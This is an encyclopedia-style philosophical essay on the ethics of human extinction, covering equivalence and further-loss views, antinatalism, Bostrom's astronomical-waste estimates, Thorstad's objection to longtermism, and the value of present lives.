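# Why human extinction would be bad: the range of moral grounds, and the case that rests on a large future

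## What extinction means, and the kinds of view about its badness

Human extinction is the permanent end of the human species. A nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an asteroid might cause it, and so might a collapse in births without any violence. Many people think it would be a catastrophe, but they agree much less about why. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that the deaths of billions cannot be the whole explanation, because billions of people will die anyway, many of them horribly and too early. The difference is that if humanity survives, other people will outlive them. Moral theories differ on whether, and how much, this matters.

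The question is fairly new. Before the nineteenth century, most educated Europeans thought that no species could vanish, because they believed a perfect God would not leave a gap in creation, and Christianity taught that life would continue in heaven after the world ended. Philosophers have compared the possible answers systematically only since about 2015, and some terms are still used loosely. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, observes that writers on extinction use "humanity" in many ways, with no clear agreement on what it means. Here it means the human species unless a source gives it another sense.

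### Going extinct and being extinct

Going extinct is the process by which humanity ends, including the deaths and suffering involved. Being extinct is the later state in which no humans exist. The distinction is like that between dying and being dead. A person may dread the pain of dying but be indifferent to being dead, or may dread both.

The philosopher Émile Torres uses this distinction to sort views into three families. Nearly everyone accepts that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it made people suffer or killed them early. What Torres calls equivalence views hold that it would be bad only in these ways, so extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct. On these views, a plague that killed everyone would be the worst possible catastrophe because it would have the highest possible death toll, but nothing bad would happen if humanity faded away without suffering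 or early deaths.

On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, perhaps because future people would have been happy, because art and science would end, or because the projects of earlier generations would stay unfinished. People who hold these views can disagree enormously about the size of the loss. On pro-extinctionist views, being extinct would be better than carrying on, though most people who hold them think a violent end would be terrible.

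Almost everyone thinks a catastrophe is worse the more people it kills. The views differ about what happens when the last person dies and humanity goes extinct. An equivalence theorist thinks extinction adds no badness beyond that of the deaths, a further-loss theorist thinks it adds a great deal, and a pro-extinctionist thinks it makes the outcome less bad.

Equivalence theorists can still take extinction very seriously. Torres, who holds the view with some qualifications, stresses that the killing of eight billion people would be an unimaginable horror, and that knowing nobody would come after them could add to the victims' despair. Vilaça (2026) criticizes Torres in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, which replies to an article that applies the scheme to artificial superintelligence and calls for corrections at several points. The three families are still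 a useful way to classify views about extinction, whether or not one accepts Torres's own.

### Worse for whom?

The disagreement between equivalence and further-loss theorists often reflects a more general one about what can make one outcome worse than another. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. An empty world seems not to count as worse on this view, since it contains nobody for it to be worse for.

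Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, states the idea precisely as what she calls the existence condition. Under this condition, outcome x is worse than outcome y only if some person exists at some time in x, and x is worse for that person than some outcome z that was available instead. Outcome z may be y, but it need not be. So if parents have a child whose life is fairly good when they could have given the same child a much better life, the condition allows that this outcome is worse than having no child, even though the child has no complaint about existing.

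On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, summed over all lives, including lives that an act brings into being. If N people ever live in outcome x, and u₁(x) is the lifetime wellbeing of the first of them, then the value of x is

V(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + u_N(x).

A thought experiment by the philosopher Jonathan Glover shows how much these two views can disagree. A pill would make everyone now alive as well off as possible, but would also make them all infertile. In Roberts's version, if everyone takes the pill, each existing person has a wellbeing of 10 and no one comes after them. If many people refuse, each existing person has only 8, but a great many future people live at 10. If n people are alive now, m people would follow, and wellbeing can be added up, as the total view requires, then refusal is worth 8n + 10m and the pill is worth 10n. Refusal is therefore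 better if m is more than a fifth of n, which would take only one rather small further generation. By the existence condition, however, taking the pill cannot be the worse choice, because everyone who exists in that outcome has 10 and no available outcome would give them more.

Roberts is responding to Jeff McMahan's account of extinction. McMahan thinks that taking the pill would make things worse, and that the explanation must refer to the people who could have had good lives. Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter for their own sakes and that a happy life benefits whoever lives it. But she argues that it doesn't follow that a person's loss counts against an outcome in which that person never exists. McMahan needs this further claim, and assuming either it or its denial would beg the question.

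People often arrive at longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, by combining the total view with the expectation of a very long future. Strong longtermism holds that this is the overriding priority. But the total view does not guarantee that human survival is good, because it also counts suffering and the welfare of animals. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that some people think early human extinction would be a net gain even by total utilitarian standards, given what humans do to other species.

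Longtermists often speak of existential risk, which is not the same as the risk of human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, which Mogensen quotes, covers any risk that intelligent life from Earth will come to a premature end, or that it will permanently lose most of its potential. The word "premature" is needed because, as Greaves remarks, the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does.

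The clause about potential makes existential risk wider than extinction. Greaves gives examples in which humans survive. In one, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a much smaller population that lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. In another, a totalitarian regime uses new technology to control the whole world permanently. In a third, climate change permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. Bostrom's definition also extends beyond humans to any intelligent life that began on Earth, which could continue after *Homo sapiens* had gone, whether or not one would welcome the successors.

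### Views that favour extinction

The best-known argument for thinking extinction desirable comes from antinatalism, which the Cambridge Dictionary defines as the belief that having children is morally wrong or that people should be encouraged not to have them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy names the South African philosopher David Benatar as probably the most influential contemporary proponent of antinatalism. He holds that coming into existence always harms the person who comes to exist.

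In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), Benatar restates his central argument by comparing a world in which a person exists with one in which that person never does. If the person exists, their pain is bad and their pleasure is good. If they never exist, the absence of pain is good, even though nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because it deprives nobody. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing, and that existing has no advantage in return. On this reasoning, a life whose only pain was one toothache would still be a net harm, no matter how much pleasure it contained.

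Benatar defends the asymmetry by arguing that it would explain four other judgments. Many people accept a duty not to create a miserable child but no duty to create a happy one. It is strange to have a child for that child's own benefit, but not to avoid having one because the child would suffer. Parents can regret having a child for the sake of that child, if the child suffers, but nobody can regret not having a child for the sake of a child who never existed. And people are rightly sad about suffering in distant places, but they are not sad that an uninhabited island has no happy people living on it.

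Some critics reject the asymmetry or explain those four judgements differently. A stronger objection accepts the asymmetry but rejects what Benatar infers from it. He argues that because existing is worse than never existing in one respect and better in none, it is worse overall. Mogensen points out that this assumes a bad thing plus a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing. Suppose someone could live for two periods, with a little pleasure worth 1 in each and no pain. Benatar says that such a life would be no worse than never existing. Now suppose the same person could instead have great pleasure worth 5 in one period and mild pain worth −1 in the other. That surely looks like the better life. But if it is better than the first life, which is no worse than never existing, then it cannot be worse than never existing either, even though it contains pain.

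To block this, Benatar would apparently have to deny that pain at one time is ever worth bearing for greater happiness at another. In 2012 he replied to critics who appeal to quantities that pleasure gives existence no advantage over never existing, however much of it there is. This does not answer Mogensen's example, which begins by comparing two lives with each other. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, similarly concludes that the asymmetry is real but that "better never to have been" does not follow from it.

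Even if the argument succeeded, it would not support killing anyone. In his 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar favours extinction that happens because people stop having children. He calls this dying-extinction and contrasts it with killing-extinction, in which something kills the members of a species until none remain. Killing cuts lives short, and a life may be worth continuing even if it would have been better not to start it.

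Benatar admits that dying-extinction would harm the last generation. Its members would lose their hopes for a future beyond themselves, and would grow old with no younger workers to raise food, run hospitals or bury the dead. He replies that some generation must suffer this no matter when humanity ends, and that waiting only adds the harm to every generation in between. At most, he would consider a phased extinction, with some births permitted so that fewer people are alive at the end.

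Negative utilitarianism holds that one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering in total, and that no amount of happiness can make up the difference. The idea grew out of remarks by Karl Popper, who later disowned this reading of them. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little if they go on living, so a negative utilitarian must apparently think it would be better if someone used the weapon than if people lived on. Many philosophers consider that reason enough to reject the theory.

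Mogensen points out that Smart's argument leaves out animals. Ending human suffering might not reduce total suffering, so negative utilitarians don't automatically have a reason to want humans alone to disappear. This correction is fair, but negative utilitarianism still implies that a weapon that painlessly destroyed all sentient life would bring about the better outcome.

Concern for animals can also support extinction without any special theory of pleasure and pain. In an essay that Mogensen discusses, the philosopher Todd May argues that the case for extinction deserves to be taken seriously because humans torment so many animals and are so unlikely to stop. Much depends on facts that are hard to establish. For instance, humans displace vast numbers of wild animals, but this counts against humanity only if those animals' lives are worth living.

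### Three test situations

In the *sudden death* case, something kills everyone at once, without pain or warning, so only the early deaths could count against going extinct in this way. An equivalence theorist who thinks, as most people do, that death harms the one who dies will call this a disaster. A follower of Epicurus, who thinks that death harms nobody, may not. Further-loss theorists will agree that it is a disaster and say that extinction also involves a further loss. Benatar condemns it because it involves killing.

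In the *universal childlessness* case, everyone freely decides not to have children, nobody dies early, and the species ends when the last people die of old age. The case must also assume that the last generation lives comfortably, though Benatar's own description makes this doubtful in practice. Under these assumptions, an equivalence theorist has nothing to object to. But Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be about the worst crime conceivable.

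The *99 or 100 per cent* case, which Derek Parfit made famous, compares a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe leaves 80 million survivors. An equivalence theorist thinks the larger one is worse by roughly those 80 million deaths. A further-loss theorist also counts the loss of the future that the survivors and their descendants would have had. That loss may be great if they would have rebuilt, and much smaller if they would have stayed in the permanent subsistence that Greaves describes.

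Theories with very different foundations can all condemn the sudden death of everyone, on the ground alone that it kills billions of people. Universal childlessness kills no one, and killing 100 per cent of people rather than 99 per cent adds comparatively few deaths. Judgements about both cases therefore depend mostly on whether and how much it matters that no people exist afterwards, and the theories disagree about that.

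## The case from a very large future

Sidgwick discusses childlessness in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, when he considers whether an act can be right for one person even if it would be disastrous for everybody to do it. He thinks one person may innocently have no children because plenty of other people will have them. He adds that condemning a universal refusal to have children assumes that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. On his utilitarian view, such a refusal would be a crime only because it would prevent the happiness of people who would otherwise have existed.

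The future-centred case begins with the same thought and adds an estimate of how much is at stake. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which step is bigger. If only deaths count, the first step is 99 times as big as the second. Parfit thought the second step was very much bigger, but he expected most people to choose the first, a prediction that psychologists have since tested.

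Parfit thought a war that killed everyone would be much worse than a war with survivors because civilisation may have so much time left. The Earth should stay habitable for at least a billion years. If a billion-year history of civilisation were a single day, its first ten thousand years would take less than one second. A war with survivors would only interrupt this history, perhaps for centuries, while extinction would end it. Parfit thought that utilitarians like Sidgwick would agree with him because of the happiness lost, and that people who care most about science, art and moral progress would agree because the greatest achievements probably lie ahead.

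### Bostrom's estimates

Parfit's argument holds even if people never leave Earth. Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled other stars. He starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he assumes contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, 10²³ people could live there at once. If each life lasted a century, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean about 30 trillion fewer lives.

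Bostrom makes a much higher estimate in the same paper by counting minds running on computers instead of biological humans. He supposes that a very advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² operations per second from the energy of one star, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. That would be enough for 10²⁵ minds per star, or 10³⁸ minds at once across 10¹³ stars. The estimate assumes that such machines are possible, that a computation can be conscious, and that operations per second are a sensible way to count minds.

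Bostrom argues that utilitarians should put reducing the risk of existential catastrophe ahead of advancing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste less than one per cent of the opportunity, whereas extinction would waste all of it. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. He notes that utilitarians who care only about people who already exist have more reason to hurry, since those people would die during a long delay.

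The phrase originally referred to the value lost by settling the stars late. Later writers mostly use it for the value that humanity would lose by going extinct, according to the EA Forum entry *Astronomical waste*.

In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom gives three estimates of how large the whole future could be, based on very different assumptions. The table converts each estimate into hundred-year lives.

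| What the estimate assumes | Future lives |
|---|---|
| One billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁶ |
| Biological humans settle the part of the universe they can reach | 10³² |
| Most future minds run on computers, across that same region | 10⁵² |

The lowest estimate is the one that most writers use, because it requires neither space travel nor conscious machines. Suppose that someone can lower the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. If humanity's survival means 10¹⁶ further lives, the expected gain is

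10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives.

So a change in probability far too small for anybody to notice is worth as much, in expectation, as saving a hundred million people. With the highest estimate the results become stranger. Bostrom gives that estimate only a one per cent chance of being right, and still finds that lowering the risk by 10⁻²⁰ is worth 10²⁰ lives. (His own figures would support an even larger number.)

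The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that every future life adds value and that each adds the same amount. It also assumes that the other 10¹⁶ lives will follow if humanity avoids extinction now, and that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is worth its full expected value. People have challenged each of these assumptions.

### Other ways of valuing future people

The number of future lives matters so much in this argument because of the total view. On a person-affecting view that accepts Roberts's existence condition, an outcome in which future people never exist is not worse on their account. The 10¹⁶ future lives therefore drop out of the calculation, leaving the eight billion people now alive. Lowering everyone's risk of sudden death by 10⁻⁸ would save 80 of them in expectation. That may still be worthwhile, but the argument for it no longer depends on a large future, as Bostrom's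 does.

Critical-level utilitarianism stays closer to the total view. It sets a level c of lifetime wellbeing, usually above zero, and adding a person improves the outcome only if that person's wellbeing is higher than c. If N future people have an average wellbeing of u, then the future is worth

N × (u − c).

Suppose c is 2. When u is 10, a future of 10¹⁶ lives is worth 8 × 10¹⁶, a fifth less than on the total view, and the case for survival is about as strong as before. When u is 1, everyone has a life worth living, but the future is worth −10¹⁶. On this view, a large population multiplies whatever the average life contributes, good or bad, so it doesn't by itself favour survival.

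Many philosophers like a positive critical level because it avoids what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On the total view, for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. But a positive critical level can also make a very populous future count as bad. Mogensen discusses a scenario from the economist Robin Hanson, in which scanned human minds do most of the work in the economy and make copies of themselves that last for minutes or hours, each to do one task. On the total view, those short existences are a benefit if they are pleasant. With a critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, each would be a loss, and the whole economy a moral catastrophe. Bostrom's highest estimate consists of minds on computers, so the value of that future depends heavily on what sort of lives they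 would have.

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, and here the result depends on who else is in the average. Let the background population be everyone whose existence and wellbeing the choice does not affect. If it contains B individuals with an average of a, then adding N future people with an average of u raises the overall average by

N(u − a) / (B + N).

If we count only humans at first, the vast size of the future makes hardly any difference to average welfare. Roughly 10¹¹ people have lived so far. If their average welfare was 5 and future people would average 10, then 10¹⁶ future lives would raise the overall average by almost exactly 5. A trillion future lives would already achieve about nine tenths of that rise, and going from 10¹⁶ to 10⁵² would add next to nothing.

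If animals count as well, B may be far greater than 10¹⁶, since most of the creatures that have ever lived were wild animals. The rise in the average is then roughly N(u − a)/B, which grows in proportion to N, as the value of a large future does on the total view. Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas have proved a general version of this result. Mogensen points out a peculiar consequence, which is that the average view now behaves like critical-level utilitarianism with the critical level at a. If most wild animals have had miserable lives, a is negative, and adding people whose lives are slightly worse than nothing would count as an improvement. Few people will regard that as a point in favour of human survival, but the result does show that rejecting the total view for the average view is not enough to dismiss the future-centred case.

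### If the future might be bad

Even on the total view, survival is good only if the good in the future outweighs the bad. Parfit returned to this question in *On What Matters* (2011) and leaned towards optimism, but he claimed only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Uncertainty about this reduces the expected value of survival and can make it negative. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that future lives have an average value of 10, and a 40 per cent chance that the average is −10. The expected average is 2, a fifth of what it would be if the good outcome were certain, but the expected total across 10¹⁶ lives is still enormous. If the bad possibility is −20 instead, the expected average is −2, and the same argument implies that survival is overwhelmingly bad in expectation.

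Some evidence supports optimism about human lives. Mogensen cites an international survey in which about 84 per cent of people called themselves very happy or quite happy, though he grants that people may exaggerate. How people feel today is also weak evidence of how humans, or their digital descendants, will feel in a million years.

On some theories, the future has to be better than on others for survival to be preferable to extinction. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On a common version of their view, a life at a wellbeing level of −10 subtracts more value than a life at 10 adds, so a future with equal numbers of each is bad, whereas on the total view it is neutral.

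Animals complicate the calculation, as Sidgwick's proviso allows. Mogensen quotes an estimate that vertebrate species on land have declined in number by an average of 28 per cent over forty years, and wild animals might become far more numerous if humans disappeared. If their lives are just worth living, choosing human civilisation over them means choosing fewer, better lives over many more that are only slightly good. This is the choice in the repugnant conclusion, and the total view may favour the animals. With a positive critical level, the typical wild animal's life would instead count as a loss, so displacing wild animals would count in humanity's favour.

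A total utilitarian could deny that enough animals would outweigh a human population by measuring wellbeing on two scales. The first is for higher goods such as autonomy and understanding. The second is for simpler pleasures and pains, and it matters only when two outcomes tie on the first. The suffering of the roughly nine billion chickens that American farms raise for meat each year could then never outweigh a population of humans who enjoy the higher goods, if that suffering registers only on the second scale. Many will find this too convenient, because it implies that no amount of animal pain, however severe, could outweigh even a small amount of human understanding.

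### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He grants the total view, a good future and the use of expected value, but argues that these assumptions don't make preventing extinction astronomically valuable, and that believing the risk to be high usually weakens the case. He is criticizing a common combination of views. Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and also thinks that reducing it is among the most valuable things anyone can do.

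Let v be the value of one century of human life, and let r be the chance that humanity goes extinct in any given century. In the simplest model, which comes from Ord, both stay the same for ever, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction. A century contributes its value only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

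The future is worth four centuries of human life if r is 20 per cent, and 999 centuries if r is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all later ones, which adds up to v/r. The expected gain is therefore

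fr × v/r = fv.

The r cancels out because two effects balance exactly in this model. When the risk is higher, removing a given fraction of it is more likely to save humanity, but humanity can then expect a shorter future. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Even removing the risk completely gains only v, one century's worth of value.

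This greatly changes the result in Bostrom's example. With a billion people living for about a century each, v is 10⁹ lives. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, lowering it by 10⁻⁸ removes a fraction f = 5 × 10⁻⁸ of it, and the gain is 50 lives instead of a hundred million. If the risk were 0.2 per cent, the same reduction of 10⁻⁸ would be worth 5,000 lives, because humanity could expect to last longer. So a reduction of a given absolute size is worth less when the risk of extinction is higher.

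The model is crude, and Thorstad tries several changes that might restore the astronomical figure. Future centuries might be more valuable than this one, because more people will live in them or live better. If a century's value grows in proportion to the time elapsed, removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk is worth half a century at today's value. If it grows with the square of the time, the gain is 4.5 centuries. If it grows with the cube, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction, the gain is about 60 centuries. These gains are modest, but if the risk is 0.2 per cent instead, growth with the square gives nearly 50,000 centuries. The gain is therefore very large only when the risk is low to begin with.

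If people today could also reduce the risk in every later century by a fraction f, the gain would be (v/r) × f/(1 − f). With a 20 per cent risk per century, removing a tenth of the risk from every century is worth five ninths of a century, and removing nine tenths is worth 45 centuries. It is hard to think of anything people could do now that would still lower the risk in a million years.

### High risk now, low risk later

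The change that does help is to let the risk fall. Many people who worry about extinction think that humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils: it has acquired the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to handle it, and if it gets through the next few centuries it will be fairly safe. Let the dangerous period last N centuries, including this one, with risk r in each, and let the risk be much lower afterwards. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

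fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S,

where S is the value of the safe future. The first part is always less than v. The second part can be very large, because it is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by everything that would follow. But humanity still has to survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, so a long dangerous period makes this part shrink very fast.

The table gives Thorstad's results for removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming a risk of 20 per cent per century during the dangerous period. The units are centuries of human life at today's value.

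| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Even the best result here falls far short of Bostrom's. A billion years is ten million centuries, so to expect a future that long, one must think that the risk will fall to about one in ten million per century and stay there. The future-centred case, at least in its astronomical form, therefore depends on the prediction that the danger is great now, that it will pass soon, and that almost none of it will ever return.

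Thorstad doubts that anyone has good grounds for this prediction of future safety. Those who think the risk is high usually think so because technology has become so destructive, and technology will presumably become more powerful. He examines three reasons for expecting safety anyway.

Ord hopes that humanity will mature as a civilisation, acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk by the required amount. If a country with a twentieth of the world's population began to act for the whole of humanity, it would be acting for twenty times as many people as before, and might take extinction about twenty times as seriously. For China and India, which each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's population, the factor would be less than seven. Such increases would be welcome, but the risk has to fall by a factor of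 about a million.

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more detailed argument. As people get richer, they benefit less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In his model, risk rises with consumption and falls with the output of a safety sector, and under certain conditions the best allocation of resources drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but his main objection is that the risks people fear most, such as engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, come from technology and not from consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since equipment for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. The model also describes what an ideally prudent society would do, whereas actual countries have an incentive to leave the expense to one another.

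The third hope is that settlements on other planets would survive a disaster on Earth. They would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand. An engineered disease could travel to Mars with the settlers' supplies. Settlements separated by light years would be safer, but they probably won't exist for thousands of years, and the table shows how little a safe future is worth today if it begins that late.

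Thorstad deliberately leaves out one further possibility, that a single capable and well-intentioned AI system could end the dangerous period by taking charge of managing the other risks. He says the question is too large for his paper. This is a considerable omission, because some of the people he is arguing against expect this to happen.

### A modest chance of lasting safety

Critics of Thorstad can reply that they need only a modest probability that the danger will pass. Suppose there are two dangerous centuries with a risk of 20 per cent each, after which the risk falls to one in ten million. Lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would then be worth about 80 million lives, because humanity has a four-in-five chance of getting through the second century and reaching a future of 10¹⁶ lives. If one gives this scenario only a 10 per cent chance of being true, the expected gain is still 8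 million lives. The 50 lives from the constant-risk model would matter to the total only if one put the probability of lasting safety below about one in a million.

The probability may be higher than that, because humanity may face some dangers only once. If building superintelligent AI is dangerous mainly during the transition, people who survive the transition won't face the same risk again every century. If such AI is impossible, no one will ever face that risk. Nuclear arsenals, by contrast, remain a threat for as long as they exist.

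Uncertainty about the level of risk also makes a long future more likely than the average risk would suggest. Suppose that the risk per century is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and that it never changes. Humanity then has about a 45 per cent chance of lasting a hundred centuries, because it would probably survive that long if the lower figure is right. If the risk were instead known to be 10 per cent, roughly the average of the two, the chance would be about one in 40,000. Over longer periods, the chance of survival depends more and more on the lowest level of risk that one takes seriously. The philosopher Nick Beckstead has accordingly argued that it would be overconfident to give human survival for a billion years either a very high or a very low probability.

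This reply refutes the claim that a high risk today defeats the future-centred case. Thorstad shows that the arguments for lasting safety are inconclusive, which can justify giving lasting safety a low probability, but not one as low as one in a million. However, the case now rests on a scenario that is probably false. In the example, that scenario contributes nearly all of the 8 million lives, and only because it contains so many people.

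The size of the reduction also needs more defence than it usually gets. Nobody can measure a change of 10⁻⁸ in the probability of extinction, and as the asteroid example shows, an attempt to make the world safer may make it more dangerous. If a project has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk by that amount and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is a fiftieth of what it would be if the project were certain to lower the risk.

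### Acting on tiny probabilities

The remaining assumption is that an agent should give a tiny chance of an enormous good its full expected value. Decision theorists call this fanaticism when it is applied without limit. If value has no upper bound, then for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Bostrom's highest estimate comes close to providing such a prize. By this reasoning, an agent who accepted that estimate and could either save a billion people for certain or lower the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ should let the billion die. Many people think this refutes the reasoning, even if they cannot say which step is wrong.

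An obvious remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but this can dismiss many small contributions that together have a large effect. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and ten thousand donors can each lower the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million. Each donor may ignore the effect of their own gift, yet together they would lower the risk by one in ten thousand, which few people would think they should ignore when everyone's life is at stake. Voters in a large election are in a similar position, and most people don't conclude that voting is pointless.

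It also matters why the probability is small. A donor's gift may be unlikely to make the difference even though the danger is quite probable and the combined effort would clearly help, as is normal for anyone who contributes to a large project. With Bostrom's figure of 10⁻²⁰, no plausible number of contributors would add up to a noticeable reduction in risk, and the stakes come from a guess about digital minds in other galaxies. The objection is much stronger against this second kind of argument. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of one in six, and thinks a serious international effort could reduce it by a few percentage points, isn't relying on tiny probabilities.

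### How much longtermism would ask

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use this reasoning to defend strong longtermism, a view about the most important decisions that people face today. It holds that in those decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and its benefits are much larger in the far future than in the near future. The view concerns which options have the best expected results, so someone can accept it and still believe that rights or special obligations sometimes come first.

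The usual argument for longtermism, as Greaves and Tarsney (2023) reconstruct it in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, begins with the claim that a few technologies, such as nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI, pose a worrying risk of existential catastrophe, and that society could do much to reduce it. The whole future is at stake, and nearly all of it lies more than a century away. If 10¹⁶ lives are still to come, and about 10¹⁰ of them fall in the next hundred years, the coming century contains only a millionth of the total. (The paper gives 10⁸ for the next century, which must be too low, since eight billion people are already alive.) So the best ways of reducing these risks have a much higher expected value than anything whose benefits arrive sooner.

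Greaves and Tarsney assume the premises and ask how much follows from them. They conclude that the premises establish what they call minimal longtermism, the view that, because of the far future, it is extremely important for certain decision-makers (philanthropists, talented people choosing a career, and some policymakers) to direct significantly more resources to those technological risks. Someone can accept this and still think that there is no other good way to improve the far future, that the far future is irrelevant to most decisions, and that once the world was spending perhaps 2 per cent of its income on these risks, further money would do more good elsewhere.

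Expansive longtermism goes beyond this in all three respects. It holds that people can greatly improve the far future in many different ways, and that effects on the far future mainly determine which option is better in nearly every decision, including everyday ones such as what to have for breakfast. It also holds that this would remain true for decades even if more than half of the world's income already went to improving the far future. Greaves and Tarsney think that this view may be true but that the arguments for it are much more speculative. The effects of most actions become impossible to predict after a few generations. Extinction is an exception because it is permanent. Better education or forecasting might help indirectly, by producing voters and officials who handle dangerous technology more sensibly, but nobody can say by how much.

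The distinction weakens a common complaint against longtermism, that it would require the present generation to make vast sacrifices for people who don't yet exist. Minimal longtermism requires only changes to some budgets and careers. But Thorstad's objection applies to it as much as to the expansive view, since both depend on the same claim about the value of reducing technological risks. Thorstad allows that some of this work may be worth doing for people alive today, in which case funding would go to much the same work without any appeal to the far future.

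### The three test situations

According to the argument from a large future, the outcome in the *sudden death* case is a disaster, but the deaths account for almost none of its badness, because eight billion lives are less than a millionth of 10¹⁶. This is a judgement about how bad the outcome is, and its defenders can add that killing people is wrong for other reasons. Even so, many people will feel that an account of why it would be terrible to kill everyone should have more to do with the people killed.

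In the *99 or 100 per cent* case, Parfit's verdict follows if the survivors would recover. The first step kills about 7.9 billion people. The second kills the remaining 80 million and also prevents 10¹⁶ future lives, so the loss is more than a million times bigger. If the risk of extinction stays at 20 per cent per century, the expected future is only four centuries of human life, or about 32 billion lives once the population has returned to eight billion. The second loss is then still roughly four times as big as the first, so Thorstad's objection greatly narrows the gap but doesn't reverse Parfit's ranking.

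*Universal childlessness* is the scenario on which the future-centred case differs most from theories that count only harm to people who exist. It loses the same future as everyone dying suddenly, so the total view counts it as nearly as bad. The loss is just as large if everyone chose freely and died contented. Sidgwick accepted this conclusion, but it holds only if future lives would be good enough on average. If their expected wellbeing is below zero, or below the critical level on views that include one, a last generation that chose to have no children would make the outcome much better.

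## Counting only people now alive

About eight billion people are alive today, and a sudden end to humanity would kill all of them. According to the present-lives case, that is reason enough to prevent it. If someone can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000.

Bostrom's argument uses the same multiplication, but with 10¹⁶ future lives in place of eight billion living people. The smaller number is much easier to defend, because one can agree that eight million deaths would be terrible without accepting the total view or predicting the next billion years. But the argument from living people works only if the danger is fairly likely and people can reduce it by far more than the 10⁻⁸ in Bostrom's example.

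The date of the catastrophe also matters. A catastrophe in 2035 would mostly kill people who are alive now, whereas one in 2150 would probably kill none of them. Strictly speaking, the present-lives case therefore gives no reason to prevent the later one. Many people who start from present lives would find this absurd and would count anyone alive when the catastrophe happens. They can do so without regretting an empty future, because they still count only the people a catastrophe would kill, not those it would prevent from being born.

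### A government's calculation

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so economists say the value of a statistical life is $10 million. They estimate this value from surveys or from behaviour, such as the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Several US agencies' central figures for 2021 were about $12 million.

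At the rounder figure of $10 million, lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth

0.001 × 335,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $3.35 trillion

to the 335 million people in the United States, or $10,000 each, even if foreigners and future people count for nothing. The figure is rough. The underlying studies usually measure what people would pay to avoid risks of around 1 in 10,000, and this risk is ten times as large. A family of four may not have $40,000 to spend on safety, however much its members want to live. But a programme that achieved the reduction for a tenth of the price would still be a bargain.

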